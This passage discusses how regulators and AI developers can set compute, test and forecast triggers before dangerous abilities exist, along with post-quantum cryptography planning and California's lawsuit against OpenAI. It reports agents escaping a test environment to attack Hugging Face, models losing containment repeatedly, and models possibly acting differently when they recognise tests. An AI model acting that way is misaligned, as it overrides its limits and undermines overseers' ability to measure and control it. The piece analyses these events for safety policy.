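For the first model, the firm could decide to rely only on answers with a predicted probability above some cut-off. It should choose the cut-off using half the tasks and check it on the other half. Even if the model gets 100 out of 100 tasks above the cut-off right, its true failure rate on such tasks could be as high as 3 per cent. A firm that can't accept that rate needs to test the model on more tasks or have a person check its answers. Developers update their models, sometimes without changing the name, so the firm should rerun a few dozen of the tasks every month, and whenever it changes the instructions or tools.

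## Making rules and plans before the knowledge exists

Governments and developers have to prepare for AI models that nobody has built and so nobody can test. They can do this without knowing what those models will discover, because most decisions depend on only a few features of the future. For example, a hospital choosing how to encrypt its patients' records needs to know how likely it is that someone will be able to break the encryption by 2040, but it doesn't need to know the method. Popper thought nobody could foresee the method.

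A rough probability is often enough to make a decision. Suppose better encryption costs the hospital £1 million and would save it £20 million if somebody broke the old cipher. The encryption is worth buying if the chance of a break is above 5 per cent, since 0.05 × £20 million is £1 million. A forecaster who puts the chance at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 60 per cent should therefore both advise the hospital to buy.

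The hospital could also wait for better evidence, if that evidence will arrive in time. If new encryption takes seven years to install, a warning three years before the old encryption is broken comes four years too late. So planners need to estimate how long their preparations will take, as well as how likely the danger is.

### Three kinds of trigger

Regulators and developers often agree in advance on a trigger, an event after which a developer has to take further precautions. The trigger may be an amount of computing power, a test result or a forecast.

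The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a risk of large-scale harm if training it takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the same requirements to models below the threshold or change the threshold.

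A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^23 operations, well below the threshold. A model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens needs about 6 × 10^25, which is above it. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training hasn't finished.

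In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds on computing power as a first filter, because computing power is related to ability and outsiders can verify it early. They did not think it should determine which precautions a developer takes. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected that year that the relation between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Recent events support her objection. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the evaluator METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A regulator who tracked only computing power would therefore have missed that acceleration.

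Developers can also stay under the figure by stopping training just short of it, or by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's abilities with much less computation. The Act's preamble counts the computation used to make artificial training data towards the figure, but a regulator may find it hard to check how a developer's supplier made the data.

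A test result is closer to what people worry about, such as whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended in 2024 that companies rely mainly on thresholds based on such results, because estimates of risk are less reliable. Setting these thresholds requires knowing which abilities are dangerous and which scores would reveal them, but not predicting when a model will reach them.

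Tests can miss abilities that nobody thought to look for, and they stop being informative once models get everything right. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached that point by August. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can test with poor prompts or too few tries. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes.

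A test result also comes only after the model exists, and the developer's staff may have been using it for weeks by then. Testing can itself cause harm. During one test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A trigger based on an AI's forecast abilities is meant to give more time to prepare. Suppose AI has made a company's research 1.5 times as fast, and this figure rises by 0.1 a month. The company wants stronger security in place before the figure reaches 2, which will happen in five months, but the security takes a year to install. If work starts only when the measured figure reaches 2, the company will be exposed for 12 months. If the company instead acts on the forecast and starts today, it will be exposed for seven months. To avoid any exposure, it would have had to start seven months ago.

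The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, includes forecasts of this kind. Companies that sign it estimate when they will develop a model in a higher risk tier than any they already have, and explain their assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A forecast can miss a sudden break in the trend. It is also the easiest of the three triggers to manipulate, because a company can often get the answer it wants by choosing which months to extrapolate from.

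### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and it combines measurement and forecasting. The company has updated the threshold since publishing its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. According to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the threshold applies whether the company observes the doubling or only anticipates it.

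The company's position changed quickly in 2026:

| Date | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|
| August | Progress has sped up, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | The company has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

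The last two statements can both be true. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the statement of 9 November covers only Claude Mythos 5.2, while the one of 10 November looks ahead to the company's future research. The November statements about the company as a whole come from documents for its sale of shares. A company can get into legal trouble for leaving a known risk out of such documents, and it can attract investors by reporting fast progress, so the declaration is not purely a safety judgement.

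METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, based on 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Using benchmark scores alone, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2, so a trigger that depended only on measurement would have been something like a coin toss.

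The August report is harder to defend. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. "Less than a factor of 2" was literally true, but a company at 1.97 would be expecting a doubling if it expected even slightly more acceleration. If the rule already covered expected speed-ups in August, it is difficult to see why Anthropic waited until November. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, also reads the policy as meaning that the company had crossed the line before it said so.

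Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure the doubling against. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the August claim as a comparison with how fast research would go without AI. METR compared the current pace with the pace before October 2025, when AI was already helping. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up since then. If the pace has doubled, AI has raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace, which is short of a doubling. But a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure, possibly above 2.

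Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that one of the models came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on evidence other than the scores, which are just the part of the analysis that readers can see. He may be right, but readers can't verify this themselves.

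Some of the visible evidence is also weak. Staff who used the best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report in May for relying on a staff survey, partly because people answer such questions inaccurately. It had also warned that the report overlooked the possibility of research speeding up a great deal before AI fully automated it, which appears to have happened.

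Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He has also promised a report on new safety and security steps. When the company declared the threshold met, it said only that it was evaluating the implications, but a threshold does little good if nobody has decided beforehand what to do when it is met.

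### How long a secret has to last

Cryptographers were planning for discoveries of unknown date long before AI companies were. Much of the world's encryption relies on RSA and similar ciphers, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Nobody has built one yet, but a spy can copy encrypted messages today, store them and read them once such a machine exists. Changing the cipher later would not protect messages the spy has already copied.

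Michele Mosca, a quantum-computing researcher, turned this into a simple rule. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to switch to a safer cipher, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old one. The data is at risk if

> x + y > z

Suppose an organisation's messages must stay secret for 10 years (x), migrating to a new cipher takes 7 years (y), and the old cipher is expected to be broken in 15 years. Then x + y is 17, so the plan is already 2 years late. A message encrypted with the old cipher in year 7, just before the migration ends, has to stay secret until year 17, but somebody can read it from year 15. Everything the organisation sends with the old cipher between years 5 and 7 will be exposed too early.

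The rule needs only a date for the break. But if 15 years is the median forecast, a plan that adds up to exactly 15 years has an even chance of failing. If the forecaster also sees a 10 per cent chance of a break within 9 years, an organisation that will accept no more than that risk should set z to 9, which makes its 17-year plan 8 years late.

Digital signatures, which show that a message or program is genuine, are usually less urgent. A forger in 2041 can't use a new machine to deceive somebody in 2026, so x is often close to zero, though not for a contract that must stand up in court for decades. The American deadlines are consistent with this difference. Federal agencies must change how their most important systems exchange secret keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign by the end of 2031, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The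 remaining systems have until 2035. An agency that meets the 2030 deadline and needs ten years of secrecy still depends on the old ciphers remaining unbroken until the end of 2040.

### An attack on the replacement

The safer ciphers also have risks. The main American replacements, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model, one of which describes a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice that both standards use.

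A panel of cryptographers who had seen the results two weeks earlier published a response the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack is faster than older ones only for ciphers much larger than the standards. An invented example shows how this can happen. Let n be the size of the lattice problem, and suppose the best older attack takes 2^n steps, while a new one takes 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ n)². The exponents are:

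| Size n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 1,280 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 2,880 |

The new attack succeeds at the larger size but has no realistic chance at the smaller one. In the real standards the corresponding size is fixed at 256, and designers add security by using more components of that size. CIRG estimates that breaking the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits.

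The panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter at the sizes people use. It still recommends moving to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the old ciphers. NIST, the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) agrees that the attack doesn't break lattice-based cryptography. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency and several large technology companies went further and urged a fast move.

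In Mosca's terms, the lattice results do not change z for RSA, because they concern a different cipher. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes work from 23 November that might change z, in which AI helped make a theoretical quantum attack on RSA more efficient. If that work moved the expected break from 15 years away to 12, the plan above would be 5 years late instead of 2.

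The rule also applies to the replacement cipher, which needs its own z. CIRG recommends systems in which people can change ciphers quickly. If this cuts y from 7 years to 1, x + y falls to 11. The sum can't fall below 10, because a quick change protects only what an organisation has not yet sent. The panel's other advice is therefore more important for long-lived secrets. It recommends choosing the highest practical security level and combining ciphers built on different mathematics, so that a spy has to break all of them. Pairing a lattice cipher with RSA protects against an unexpected flaw in lattices for now, but adds little once a large quantum computer exists.

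Anthropic's failures are also useful evidence. The company found no better way to attack mainstream lattice ciphers with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but have fewer patterns to exploit. CIRG counts this as meaningful support for the security of unstructured lattices. The strength of that support depends on how much effort went into the model's search, so the panel wants laboratories to publish what they attempted and how much effort they spent.

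People could have prepared for an attack like this one without foreseeing it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, an earlier Claude model had already helped researchers weaken HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, in July. That was a good reason to expect further attacks, but not a basis for predicting which cipher would be next.

### What a developer should have foreseen

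Courts sometimes have to decide what a person should have foreseen. In a 1983 negligence case about a man hit by a car while he stood in a phone booth, California's Supreme Court held that the general character of a harm has to be foreseeable, but not the precise way it happens.

California is now making a similar argument about AI. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. These are not negligence claims, so the phone-booth standard may not apply directly, but foreseeability is central to the state's account. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable"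 and alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed protections while testing them, used a flawed test environment, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson says the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports, and that California's suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

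An event can be both unprecedented and foreseeable. No agents had done quite this before, but OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state also says that the models "do not behave predictably". This is consistent with its case, because someone who can't predict what an agent will do next can still predict that, among hundreds of capable agents in a poorly secured environment, some will probably escape.

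The stronger defence is that a general warning doesn't show that OpenAI should have expected *this* enclosure to fail in July, so the most important evidence is what the company's staff had seen by then. The complaint says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Only incidents before the July attack help show whether OpenAI could have foreseen it. One possible example is from June, when OpenAI models allegedly took non-public data from Australian government websites.

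OpenAI's point about other laboratories helps its case on fairness but hurts its case on foreseeability, because developers can plan for a problem they have all identified. Four days earlier, civil society groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, along with OpenAI, over similar incidents in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). No court had ruled on California's case when IBTimes UK reported on it.

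The state's use of OpenAI's old warnings could discourage other companies from publishing their own. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring companies to publish forecasts and letting them defend themselves by showing that they acted on those forecasts.

### Objections to acting on forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases to count and no accepted theory from which to derive a probability. Their objection is convincing for extinction, but weaker for most of the triggers discussed here. Research speed and test scores have past data, and forecasts of either can be checked within months. Past forecasts of AI progress have often been poor, mostly because forecasters underestimated it, which is a reason to act earlier.

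False alarms are a more serious problem. If a regulator acts whenever the forecast chance of a dangerous ability reaches 20 per cent, four out of five alarms at that level will be false even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Each false alarm could delay a useful product. The regulator can limit the damage by matching the precaution to the probability. A 5 per cent chance may justify an extra round of tests, while halting a training run might require a 50 per cent chance.

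Companies also have a stake in their own forecasts. A company that dislikes regulation can predict slow progress, and a market leader might predict danger in order to burden its rivals. Outside evaluators can reduce this problem if they see the data, though METR's experience shows that a company may then stop them from publishing their reasons. A regulator with the legal power to see the unredacted evidence would be in a better position.

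Deutsch's objection, that people cannot list what no one has thought of yet, applies to triggers that name an ability. It is less of a problem for triggers that measure an effect, such as the pace of research. It is also less of a problem for precautions that work against many dangers at once, such as making a model hard to steal and easy to shut down, because these make the model safer whatever it turns out to know.

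Waiting until the evidence is certain also requires a forecast. A government that does nothing until somebody measures a dangerous ability is assuming that it will still have time to respond.

### A checklist for a forecast-based rule

1. **Margin.** Set the trigger below the dangerous level by at least the progress expected between two tests and while the safeguards are going in. If scores rise by 2 points a month, tests are 2 months apart and safeguards take 3 months, the margin should be 10 points. If scores might plausibly rise by 4 points a month, make it 20.
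2. **Retesting.** Fix the longest allowed gap between tests, and test sooner after new training or new tools. Test the safeguards as well. rud.is notes that Anthropic took months to notice an 11-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests.
3. **Published forecasts.** Before training ends, publish a probability, a date and a resolution criterion, and publish the score afterwards. If the details are too sensitive, give them to an outside reviewer and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint.
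4. **A named person.** Say who acts when a result falls outside the forecast range, how many days they have, and what they can stop without asking permission. If progress is slower than forecast, the same person should decide which precautions to relax.
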